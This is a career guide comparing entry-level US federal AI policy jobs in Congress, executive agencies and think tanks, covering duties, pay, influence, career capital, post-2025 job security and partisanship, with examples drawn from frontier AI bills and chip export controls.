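# Congress, executive agencies or think tanks as a first job in US AI policy

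## The three employers and the first jobs they offer

US AI policy is the body of laws, budgets, regulations and official standards that the American government uses to deal with artificial intelligence. People who want to work on it in Washington usually start in Congress, the executive branch (the White House and the federal departments and agencies) or a think tank, which is an organisation outside government that researches policy and tries to persuade officials to adopt its proposals. This comparison covers only federal policy. States write AI laws too, and California and New York have both put rules on the largest AI developers, but state jobs differ too much in pay and calendar to cover here.

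### What each employer does

Congress writes the laws, sets the budget and questions the agencies that carry both out. People in Washington call it the Hill, and it has two main sorts of office. A personal office serves one senator or representative on every issue that comes up, from AI to a constituent's missing benefit cheque. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, likens these offices to 535 small businesses, each with its own way of working. Committee offices serve the committees that examine bills before the full chamber votes. Their staff specialise in the committee's subjects and do much of the drafting. The committees busy with AI include the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, and 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* lists both among its targets. Policy jobs in both sorts of office are almost always partisan,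 and staffers who have worked for one party rarely switch to the other.

The executive branch puts laws and presidential orders into practice. The Executive Office of the President, the formal name for the White House as an institution, has about 2,000 people in more than 20 offices who set priorities and coordinate the rest of the branch. The departments and agencies below it do most of the work and employ most of the people. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which AI chips American companies may sell abroad, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, few people start their careers in the White House, and most arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank. A first job in the executive branch is therefore more likely to be in a department or agency.

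A newcomer's first agency job is likely to be in the civil service. Agencies hire these career employees without regard to party, and they normally stay when the president changes. The administration also chooses roughly 4,000 political appointees across the executive branch, who normally leave when it does. 80,000 Hours describes an appointment as an unusual first move for anyone without exceptional connections.

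Think tanks have no legal powers. Their staff study a problem, write up their findings, bring people together to debate them, and try to get the work to congressional staffers or officials who can use it. Some think tanks have a party or an ideology and some avoid both, and there is no clear line between think tanks and advocacy organisations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) presents itself as bipartisan and treats AI largely as a matter of national security and competition with China. *Research Assistant, Digital Policy*, a job advertisement from the Center for Data Innovation, describes the organisation as "unapologetically pro-innovation". Junior researchers work on their think tank's questions, so which one they join matters at least as much as the decision to work at a think tank.

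### The jobs, and an ordinary week in each

The most junior position in Congress is an internship. *Congressional internships*, a guide for applicants, recommends it because it is often open to people with no policy contacts and leads to full-time jobs. Interns are unlikely to work on AI, and 80,000 Hours warns that they will probably spend much of their time answering phones.

The first salaried job is usually staff assistant. The Senate Employment Office's *Position Descriptions* lists a bachelor's degree and up to two years of experience for the role. Staff assistants do front-desk work, and other staff handle policy. In an ordinary week, they answer calls and voicemail, greet visitors, train interns to lead Capitol tours, handle requests for flags, and log the mail. Some also drive the senator to events, including on nights and weekends.

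A legislative correspondent works closer to policy. The correspondent sorts constituents' letters by subject, researches each subject enough to draft a standard reply, and writes individual answers to letters that no standard reply fits. If several hundred people write about a bill on AI chatbots for children, the correspondent has to read the bill and explain the senator's position on it. Correspondents also meet with constituent groups and help senior colleagues track legislation and prepare hearings. The Senate Employment Office lists the job as entry to mid level. *How I got an entry level role in Congress*, a first-hand account of a job search, treats it as entry-level only in the House, because Senate offices tend to want previous full-time experience on the Hill.

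Legislative assistants each handle a portfolio of issues. They draft bills and amendments, recommend how to vote, brief the member and sit behind them at hearings. In the Senate this is a second or third job. Offices there look for at least three to five years of policy experience, or two to four for legislative aides, the rank below. Promotion is quicker in the House, and the Senate's own career chart shows correspondents moving to the House to become aides or assistants. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*, an older review, puts the usual wait for legislative work at one to two years. Committees have their own front-desk job and, above it, a research assistant post for people with a year or two of policy experience. Research assistants do background research, help draft legislation and line up witnesses.

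In an agency, the equivalent job is entry-grade analyst, and the work depends heavily on the office. 80,000 Hours notes that some agency staff design research programmes while others manage defence contracts. In an office that writes rules, an analyst might spend Monday to Wednesday summarising companies' comments on a draft for a senior colleague, then sit in on a call with another agency that has to agree to the rule, then revise two pages of text after the lawyers have read them. In an office that tests AI models, the analyst might help to plan an evaluation or write up its results. Agency analysts work on a narrower subject than their counterparts in Congress and stay with it for longer.

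At a think tank, the newcomer is a research assistant. CNAS's *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*, a 2026 advertisement for a post on the AI strategies of middle powers, is unusually detailed. The assistant reviews literature, runs roundtables and dinners, takes notes, manages budgets and contact lists, drafts grant applications, and updates the programme's web pages and social media. The assistant also co-writes reports and publishes commentaries on the news. Other think tanks offer a similar mixture. AEI's *Research Assistant, Technology Policy* describes a job at the American Enterprise Institute supporting one senior fellow and a team of outside fellows. At the Center for Data Innovation, the first duty listed is a weekly newsletter. There is plenty of administration here too, but some of the writing appears under the assistant's own name,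 whereas a correspondent's letters go out under the senator's.

### Entry requirements, pay and hours

None of the three employers has formal entry requirements that are hard to meet. The table lists what a newcomer needs and can expect. "GS" stands for the General Schedule, the pay scale for most office jobs in the federal government.

| | Congress | Federal agency | Think tank |
|---|---|---|---|
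| Degree | Bachelor's preferred | Bachelor's usually qualifies for GS-5, or GS-7 with good marks; master's for GS-9 | Bachelor's required at CNAS, master's preferred |
| Citizenship | Usually needed; some jobs open to green card holders | Needed for most jobs | Legal right to work in the US at CNAS |
| Security clearance | Not listed for junior Senate policy jobs | Needed for many jobs in defence, intelligence and foreign policy | Not listed at CNAS |
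| Length of hiring | No fixed timetable; offices fill vacancies as they arise | Often months before a reply; a clearance can take over a year | No fixed timetable |
| Annual pay | House medians: staff assistant $61,643, correspondent $62,921, legislative assistant $80,110. Senate: $58,173, $68,551, $93,124 | Starting pay in Washington: GS-5 about $46,600, GS-7 $57,736, GS-9 $70,623 | Roughly $40,000 to $56,000, on thin evidence |
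| Hours | Often 60 or more a week in session | 40 a week as standard | Full time, with some evening events and travel |

The House figures come from *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which is Congress's own research staff. The Senate figures come from a companion report. Both give 2025 pay in 2026 dollars. They probably overstate what a new hire would earn, because they cover only people who held the same job for the whole year and they include bonuses and overtime. The House has a minimum salary of $45,000, which is a safer figure to budget with.

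Agency pay is easier to predict because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources office, publishes a rate for every grade. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* gives the current rates for the Washington area. US Tax Tools (2026) reproduces OPM's rate for GS-7, and another page on the site does the same for GS-9. The GS-5 figure is the 2025 rate in FederalPay's *GS Locality Rates* plus the 1% rise of January 2026.

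Much less salary information is available for think tanks. Tufts University's *Introduction to Working in Policy and Research*, an undated page from a careers office, gives an expected salary of $40,000 to $50,000 for most research jobs. ZipRecruiter's *Policy Think Tank* lists an events assistant job at the Hudson Institute with a salary of $52,000 to $56,000. The CNAS advertisement gives no salary, so applicants may want to ask early.

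The common advice that Congress pays poorly now looks out of date for the most junior jobs. 80,000 Hours calls entry-level pay there notoriously low, and its older staffing review says that Congress generally pays less than the executive branch. But between 2016 and 2025, median pay for House staff assistants rose by about 34% after inflation, while General Schedule pay in Washington fell by about 2%. The median House staff assistant now earns more than a new GS-7 analyst. Comparing a median with a starting rate isn't quite fair, and a 60-hour week offsets much of the advantage. Someone with a master's degree who can enter at GS-9 will still usually do better in an agency, but a graduate with only a bachelor's degree has no strong financial reason to avoid Congress.

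Hill offices have high turnover, but a University of Virginia careers guide says many openings are highly competitive and offices do not always advertise them. It says the weeks just after an election are a good time to look. Agencies advertise their openings, but 80,000 Hours describes their hiring process as slow and opaque, with strict rules even on application format.

The past two years have also made the agency route less certain. Fortune (2026) reports 386,826 departures from the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026, including thousands of recent hires still on probation. The government has since started to recruit young people again, but mostly for work outside policy. FedManager's *OPM Launches Hiring Push for Certain Workers as Agencies Continue Workforce Streamlining* describes a new portal for early-career applicants with links to jobs in finance, human resources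 and project management. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* reports a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000. According to FedScoop, the first of them were starting work by late May 2026. The Tech Force gives young software engineers a well-paid way into government, but neither scheme offers much to a politics graduate who hopes to write AI rules at the Commerce Department.

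### Three terms, and the people who give the advice

Career advisers lean on three ideas when they compare these jobs.

Career capital means the skills, knowledge, contacts, credentials and reputation from a job that help a person get and do later jobs. An intern who never works on AI policy still gains career capital by making friends who will tell them about staff assistant openings.

Personal fit is how likely a person is to do well in a kind of work and stay in it. Someone who likes to spend three months on one report may thrive at a think tank but burn out in a Senate office.

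A policy window is a short period when an issue has enough attention for a policy change to pass. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Most published advice on choosing between the three employers comes from two organisations, and both have a stake in what readers decide. 80,000 Hours wants people to take jobs where they can do the most good, and on AI it judges jobs largely by their effect on catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. That standard influences its advice, which is generally against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence over AI, because promotion takes a long time. A reader who wants a steady career in public service, and doesn't think the crucial decisions will come in the next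 few years, could accept the same facts and choose an agency.

The other adviser is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the career website emergingtechpolicy.org. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, its call for applicants, describes it as a non-partisan non-profit that supports new talent in technology policy. Its fellowship places people in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of these employers, though it does have a reason to make policy careers, and especially fellowships, look attractive. Its guides invite readers to fill in a form so that Horizon can match them with openings.

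80,000 Hours and Horizon are also not independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected sources. 80,000 Hours sends its readers to Horizon's website for detail, and its landscape guide names the Horizon Fellowship as a quick way into policy work.

Both rely largely on the judgement of people who have done the work, which is useful but weak evidence. The 80,000 Hours review of congressional staffing draws on conversations with four people, books and a few academic studies, and acknowledges that there isn't much research on what staffers achieve. 80,000 Hours' *Think tank research* draws on published sources and interviews with three think tank employees, and is labelled a "shallow investigation". The age of some guides is also a problem. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Explore every episode of the podcast Policy Career Guides* (2025),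 a catalogue of audio versions of the guides, lists last revision dates from 2023 to 2025. The guide to full-time jobs in Congress was last revised in November 2023, before the federal departures of 2025 and the latest rises in staff assistants' pay.

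## How much a junior employee can influence policy

80,000 Hours advises people who want to reduce the risks from AI to work in powerful institutions. Applied to a first job, the argument for this advice has four premises.

1. The institution can change AI policy.
2. Its junior staff share in that power.
3. One junior person's work alters the result.
4. The altered result is better than what would have happened without them.

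All four conditions have to be met. An intern who answers the phones for the most powerful committee in the Senate has almost no influence on policy, even though the committee does. A job that fails this test can still be worth taking for its career capital.

### The employer's power over AI

80,000 Hours distinguishes formal from informal power and thinks the informal kind can matter as much. Formal power is legal authority, such as the authority to pass a law, set a budget or write a rule that companies must follow. Informal power includes advice, coordination and agenda-setting. A think tank's report isn't binding, for example, but it may persuade someone to use their legal authority.

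Congress has the most formal power of the three employers because it writes the laws and controls a budget of roughly $6 trillion a year, but it rarely uses this power on technology. According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, Congress last passed a comprehensive technology law 30 years ago. Most changes become law as part of a bill Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

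Some congressional offices have far more power than others, and 80,000 Hours gives three rules of thumb:

- Senate offices usually matter more than House offices. There are only 100 senators, and a single one can stall a bill or demand concessions.
- Committees matter more than personal offices, because they revise bills and decide whether to move them forward.
- The majority party matters more than the minority, because it controls the committee chairs and decides which bills come up for a vote.

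These rules apply when all else is equal, which is rare. An influential member of Congress can have more influence than a committee, and an effective representative can achieve more than some senators.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported, and they take over in January. Staff of Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, who spent 2026 working for the minority party, will then be working for the majority. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lays out six principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, for governing frontier AI (the most advanced models). President Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes.

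Congress also has detailed bills to work on. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
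|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government could limit how fast models' capabilities grow |

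If one of these bills passes, Commerce will become a much more powerful place to work, but that could take a while. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of them had reached the House floor. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed tomorrow, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, limit capability growth. The Center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an uncertain place to look for influence for now. A November Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. According to the same story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S.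 center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

The White House has also been using informal power. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. That is much faster than any of the bills could work, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

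A newcomer to an agency may find that the big decisions about frontier models are made in the White House, where few people start their careers. But some agencies have strong powers of their own. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has investigated companies for deceptive claims about "AI-powered" products. Applicants can learn more by asking what a particular office can do than by considering the executive branch as a whole.

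A think tank's informal power depends on whether anyone with formal power trusts it.

### How much of it reaches junior staff

A junior employee's influence on policy in Congress depends on rank. Interns mostly answer phones, and staff assistants and correspondents also have little say in policy. Real responsibility begins with the legislative assistant. When 80,000 Hours says that many congressional staff own broad policy portfolios early in their careers, it is describing staff at that rank or above.

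People can climb unusually quickly in Congress. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer might go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. That is an optimistic case, and offices vary. Some run everything from the top, while others let junior staff lead meetings and write legislation.

Staff who do get the AI portfolio may have a lot of freedom. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes a common request from Hill staff whose boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no other direction. A staffer who understands the subject can shape the member's position in an office like that. A lobbyist can too, and the article describes how company-sponsored briefings fill the gap when staff lack technical knowledge.

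80,000 Hours argues that decision makers in agencies often defer to expert staff, so even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference. But it also advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step. These positions are consistent if "relatively junior" means a specialist with a few years' experience, which an entry-grade analyst usually isn't.

Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with former White House adviser Dean Ball, shows more concretely how staff influence policy. Ball was the lead author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan. When two agencies' comments on the draft were incompatible, he could often decide between them because he "held the pen". Ball also complains about officials who sent him memos that recommended a policy, left out most of the context and gave him two hours to approve it. He is criticizing the permanent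 bureaucracy, but his complaint is also decent evidence that the people who write memos have power.

An entry-level analyst has a little influence over policy. If the analyst is summarising companies' comments on a draft rule and leaves one out, a senior colleague may never learn of that comment. But the analyst's influence depends on how much senior officials delegate. The Statecraft interviewer cites reports from May 2025 that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was personally approving every contract worth more than $100,000. A department run that way leaves few decisions to junior staff.

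At a think tank, it is usually the senior fellow who has access to officials. A research assistant's work reaches them when the fellow passes on a paragraph or figure the assistant produced. Articles under the assistant's own name are good for a CV, but officials may never read them.

### Whether one person changes the result

An office with a vacancy will hire someone, so a new hire's influence is the difference between what they do and what the next candidate would have done.

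The rules of thumb for Congress rank offices by power but don't account for how many capable people already work there. Hammond sees a shortage of technical talent across Congress, "but especially on the right". Someone who knows AI well and is happy to work for Republicans might influence policy more in a Republican minority office than as the fifth AI specialist on a Democratic committee staff.

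The main disagreement is about which kind of work is in short supply. 80,000 Hours says good ideas are often less of a bottleneck than implementation, by which it means getting the details right, handling disputes between agencies and drafting language that holds up. If so, government jobs look better than think tank jobs.

The claim is plausible, but 80,000 Hours offers little evidence for it. Its main historical example is the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. The example shows that popular legislation can fail, but not that implementation was the problem. Perfect enforcement of rules on prescriptions would have done little about illegal fentanyl, so better ideas might have helped more than better implementation.

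In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss argues for working outside government. Moss runs a think tank on energy and poverty and used to be a senior State Department official. Most of his policy work consists of unpublished one- and two-page memos, each written to get a particular person to do a particular thing. Publicity can ruin this work because he wants officials to treat the policy as their own.

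His best example is the US Development Finance Corporation, a government agency whose blueprint he helped write with a colleague, Ben Leo. They first took the idea to Bob Corker, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who told them it was terrible and explained why. They came back with answers to his objections. By the third conversation, Corker's staffer was suggesting ways to improve the proposal.

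Moss and 80,000 Hours both think a clever idea is worth little until somebody does the tedious work of making it usable. Moss thinks plenty of excellent analysis sits unused because nobody has turned it into something an official can absorb. They disagree about where the person doing that work needs to be employed. The Corker story shows that outsiders can do much of the design work, although it also needed a staffer on the inside. But outsiders can't enforce a rule or settle a dispute between two agencies.

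The story is also about experienced people. A 23-year-old research assistant is unlikely to get three conversations with a committee chair, and even Moss describes his failure rate as "huge". 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, as saying that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if the standard is getting policy implemented.

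Most work in Congress fails by that standard too, but the text of a failed bill can be reused. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages. A month later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. The staffers' work on the June draft was probably useful even though the draft didn't become law.

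Even when a policy changes, it can be very hard to tell who changed it. The June draft would have overridden many state AI laws. FAI notes that this drew substantial criticism, and that the July bill limited the override to new state laws on a few subjects, such as auditing and incident reporting. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI, 2026). By December, all three frontier bills left stronger state laws in place. The groups' letter may have caused this, but there is no evidence that it did, and public opinion or the sponsors' own staff might explain it just as well. A research assistant who drafted two paragraphs of the letter therefore couldn't be sure that their work had influenced the bills.

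### Whether the change is an improvement

A junior employee with influence can make things worse. 80,000 Hours considers this risk higher in government than in most other AI governance work, because government moves slowly and resists change. Reversing a bad policy is much harder than correcting a bad think tank report. 80,000 Hours lists three ways to do accidental harm: tying AI safety to one political camp, giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, and suppressing technology that would have been very beneficial. For example, a junior evaluator might run a sloppy test that an official later relies on to announce that a model is safe.

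In its reply, 80,000 Hours mostly advises caution. It recommends ruling out actions that might do great harm, learning from more experienced people, and taking on projects that match one's abilities. This is sensible advice, and a first job in a large institution more or less enforces it. A supervisor, several lawyers and a political appointee review a new analyst's work before it becomes policy, which limits both the good and the harm the analyst can do.

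Supervision helps prevent blunders, but it doesn't help when experts disagree about what would be good. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would have overridden so many state laws. A staffer who spent the spring strengthening that draft could have done excellent work on a bill that would do more harm than good, and wouldn't have learned this from a supervisor.

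How long a mistake lasts depends on the employer. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in its first week, whereas laws tend to outlast a change of president. An essay in Asterisk therefore argues that Congress should write more AI policy into law, so that good policy doesn't disappear so easily. Bad laws also last, so work in Congress has both the most lasting benefits and the most lasting errors. A think tank report binds nobody, so its errors do damage only if someone in government acts on them.

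### Chip export controls from all three sides

US export controls on AI chips illustrate these points. The chips are essential for training advanced AI, and the controls are meant to keep the best ones away from China.

Congress provided the legal authority for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act, which it passed in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. Republican and Democratic presidents have since used the government's export powers very differently. According to 80,000 Hours, the first Trump administration mainly blacklisted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration then restricted whole categories of advanced chips and persuaded allies to do the same.

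Staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security do the detailed work of specifying which items the rules cover and which countries may buy them. This is almost purely implementation, where a careless definition could let a company sell a slightly altered chip that does the same job. But in the Statecraft interview, Ball says that White House staff heavily influenced the Biden-era chip controls, though he is partly repeating what others told him. He adds that the second Trump administration has generally left such rules to Commerce. An analyst who kept the same job at the Bureau through the change of president may therefore have moved closer to the decisions.

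The think tanks' contribution is the hardest to trace. Their analysts had no authority over the rules, so they could only offer officials evidence and proposals. If Moss is right about how influence works, the memos that mattered most were probably private. Someone who joins a think tank to work on chip controls may never know whether they made a difference.

In 2025, the second Trump administration rolled back the broad controls and put more emphasis on AI progress at home. The rollback didn't require a vote in Congress, and it undid much of the effect of years of work at Commerce and in the White House. The 2018 law remained in place, so a future president could tighten the rules again.

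Congress returned to the subject in early December 2026, when both chambers held hearings about Nvidia chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied knowing about it, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Although a hearing can't restore an export rule, it can make the secretary defend the current rules in public. A committee's research assistant might write the background memo that a senator reads the night before the hearing.

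## What each first job is worth later

A first job is usually worth most for what it leads to, because junior staff have so little influence on policy. 80,000 Hours suggests judging a job's career capital by whom a person would meet, what they would learn, which skills they would practise and how good the job would look to the next employer. It also suggests considering flexibility, because some jobs make it harder to get others.

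The table applies these questions to typical junior jobs. Individual offices vary a lot, and a junior employee may learn more from a good mentor at a little-known organisation than from working at a famous one.

| | Congress | Federal agency | Think tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Fast briefing, writing in someone else's voice, negotiating with other offices | Technical analysis, getting a document through a bureaucracy | Research, longer writing, organising events |
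| Subject knowledge | Broad and shallow, with little AI at first | Narrow and deep | Deep on the programme's topics |
| Contacts | Other offices, lobbyists and advocates | Mostly colleagues and partner agencies | Researchers, plus officials the senior fellow knows |
| Credentials | Hill experience, which employers across Washington value | Sometimes a security clearance | Publications under one's own name |
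| Freedom to move | Good within one party | Fairly good under either party | Depends on the think tank's politics |

A security clearance takes a long time to get, so an analyst who already has one is a more attractive candidate for other jobs that require one.

Work that impresses one employer may not impress another. In a guide for interns in *Launchpad*, a Horizon Institute for Public Service newsletter, Jarom Gordon advises applicants to match their writing samples to the job. Think tanks often expect a policy brief or blog post, whereas a good letter to a constituent is more useful for a job on the Hill than a ten-page research paper. Nearly every policy employer likes a memo that explains a complicated issue and lays out the options, so volunteering to write one makes sense.

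Temperament matters too, because a poor fit often leads to burnout. Congress suits sociable people who enjoy politics and don't mind switching subjects several times a day. Agencies suit people who want to know one subject thoroughly and can tolerate slow procedures. Horizon's guide to personal fit says many people also prefer agencies for their expert colleagues, narrow portfolios, steadier hours and security. Think tanks suit people who can spend weeks on one report, but research assistants also organise dinners, and anyone who hates doing that won't enjoy the job much.

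### Three years on the Hill or three at a think tank

80,000 Hours thinks three years as a congressional staffer often signals deeper, more applied knowledge of policy and politics than three years at a think tank. It also recommends junior think tank jobs as preparation for Congress or the executive branch. These claims are compatible because someone could spend a year at a think tank, publish two papers on chip smuggling, use them to get a job in a House office and stay there for three years. Many junior congressional staffers come from think tanks.

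The argument for starting in Congress is that staff see firsthand why policies fail, though this probably applies only to those who become legislative assistants. A legislative assistant whose amendment fails because a committee chair dislikes one clause learns something that a research assistant at a think tank can only read about. Someone who spent most of three years handling the front desk and the mail would have less to show for it, and a think tank hiring for a project on AI chips might prefer the research assistant.

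The comparison also leaves out congressional staff who burned out. Those who last three years have coped with the hours and the politics, so employers may be right to value Hill experience even if the job itself teaches less than they think.

80,000 Hours gives no data for the claim, and the rest of the advice about moving between the three employers is also testimony. A proper test would follow similar people who started in different places and compare their jobs ten years later. Applicants can do a crude version by looking up people who hold the job they want and checking where they started. Gordon sensibly suggests talking to people who are two or three years ahead, though this only reaches people who stayed in policy.

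Think tank jobs offer a route into the executive branch that jobs in Congress mostly don't. New administrations often recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and a senior fellow who gets an appointment sometimes brings a junior researcher along. A research assistant at a Democratic-leaning think tank would have to wait until at least January 2029 for a Democratic administration, and would then need luck, since the fellow might not be appointed.

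### Starting at the bottom of the civil service

80,000 Hours advises against starting at the bottom of the civil service because promotion is slow. It makes an exception for people with a lot of career capital from elsewhere, such as several years in industry, which can let them enter at a higher grade.

The advice is reasonable for someone who plans to rise through the ranks. The General Schedule has 15 grades, and a strong performer in Congress might have an influential policy role long before a peer in an agency reaches the top grades.

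People who join an agency don't have to stay and seek promotion. An analyst who spends two years on export licences at the Bureau of Industry and Security learns how companies get round the rules, and few congressional offices or think tanks have anyone who knows that. The case against starting at an agency is much weaker for that kind of job than for a general administrative post.

Promotion may also speed up. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, says close to half of the federal workforce is within ten years of retirement age (Rogelberg, *The federal government shed 385,000 employees last year*, 2026). Retirements create vacancies higher up, unless the administration abolishes the jobs, as it has often done recently.

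### Job security after 2025

Job security was traditionally the best reason to choose an agency, but the federal workforce shrank by 258,108 people between 20 January 2025 and September 2026, according to OPM's *Workforce Changes*. Some of the latest Defense Department data is incomplete. About 141,000 people took deferred resignation, an offer of several months' paid leave in return for quitting.

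New federal employees are more exposed to job loss than most. They generally spend their first one or two years on probation, according to *Federal Workforce* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Across the 11 agencies GAO examined, 19% of probationary employees left in 2025, compared with 15% of all employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Probationary Workers Left Federal Jobs at Higher Rate, GAO Finds* (2026). The gap varied a lot between departments. At Energy, GAO found that 34% of probationary employees left, compared with 19% of all employees, while at Defense both rates were about 14%.

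A third of Energy's probationary staff left in one year, which makes it hard to think of these jobs as safe. But the figures don't show how likely a graduate was to lose their job, because some new employees always quit and the probationary group includes experienced staff who had just become managers.

Agency jobs also became harder to get. At 22 major agencies, GAO counted about 127,000 hires in 2025, roughly one for every three departures. In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (2026), Abigail Haddad analyzed OPM data and found that permanent staff were again leaving at about their usual rate from January to August 2026, while permanent hiring was about a quarter below normal. Of the two dozen agencies that usually do most of the hiring, only Justice and NASA were back to their normal hiring level, and nearly half were hiring at less than half of theirs.

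An applicant should therefore look up workforce data for the particular agency, though this may be difficult for now. In early December, OPM disabled public access to two of its workforce dashboards while it reviewed the data (Heckman, 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information publicly available*).

Legal protections have also changed. Since 2 September 2026, an OPM rule has left dismissed probationary workers with very limited ways to appeal, according to Legis1. In June, President Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 mostly senior employees into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which lets the government remove them at will. Kupor says 97% of the positions are at GS-15 or above (Bednar 2026, *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*).

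The Schedule Policy/Career order doesn't affect an ordinary new analyst, but it makes a long civil service career less attractive because the senior policy jobs may no longer be secure. It may also reach more junior staff, and already covers some at GS-13 and GS-14, mostly at the White House budget office. The administration originally estimated that it would move about 50,000 people, and Bednar thinks it started with fewer to improve its chances in court, where unions and other groups are challenging the policy. *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner 2026) reports that some agencies have begun to advertise vacancies as Schedule Policy/Career or as planned for conversion to it, so applicants can check the advertisement.

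Agency jobs are now most secure in mid-career, after probation and before the senior policy grades, so that security is of limited use to someone choosing a first job.

Jobs in Congress depend on elections. Representatives face one every two years, and a defeated member's staff have to find other work, which is why many Republican staffers are looking for jobs this December. Committee staff can also lose their jobs, because a party that loses its majority usually loses committee posts. 80,000 Hours calls long-term job security on the Hill rare but gives no turnover figures. Turnover also helps newcomers, since every departure creates a vacancy that a staff assistant might fill.

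Think tank jobs often depend on grants. The research assistant at CNAS helps write the grant applications. If a funder loses interest in AI, a job may disappear when the money runs out. Applicants can ask which grant would pay their salary and when it ends.

The three employers are hard to rank without comparable figures. A civil servant who has finished probation probably still has more job security than a staffer whose boss barely won the last election, but a new analyst may not. *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an administration struggling to interest students in federal careers, so an agency job could be easier to get than it was.

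### Party labels

People can acquire a party label before their first policy job. 80,000 Hours lists interning with a member of Congress, donating to a campaign, registering with a party and even joining a partisan student group as ways this can happen. Each may help with one party and hurt with the other, especially for jobs that involve political vetting.

A first job in Congress identifies someone with a party more strongly than one at an agency or think tank, because almost all congressional policy jobs are partisan. This makes it easier to move between offices of the same party and later to get a political appointment. It also rules out jobs in the other party's offices, and most appointments while that party holds the White House. Someone who starts with a Democratic senator in January 2027 can expect plenty of openings in the new Democratic Congress but will probably wait at least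 two years for an executive branch appointment.

Civil servants don't need to belong to a party, but some agencies have a political reputation. People in Washington often see the State Department as left-leaning and the Department of Homeland Security as conservative, so a few years in either may lead a later employer to make assumptions about a person's politics. 80,000 Hours notes that some analysts see signs of political vetting in the Trump administration's recent hiring policies. A junior researcher at a think tank generally takes on its political reputation, if it has one.

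A Republican label may be especially useful in AI policy because fewer people have one. In an interview with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues that the left has invested much more in training technology policy staff and getting them into congressional offices. He thinks demand for them on the right has grown. Samuel Hammond of FAI also thinks the shortage is worst on the right. Both have worked at right-of-centre organisations, so they know the shortage well but also have a reason to encourage recruits.

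None of this is a good reason to fake a party allegiance, because a staffer who disagrees with most of what a senator stands for will have to defend it every day. People with no strong party preference give up the most by accepting a party label, so they have more reason than others to consider an agency or a non-partisan think tank.

### Whether to specialise in AI early

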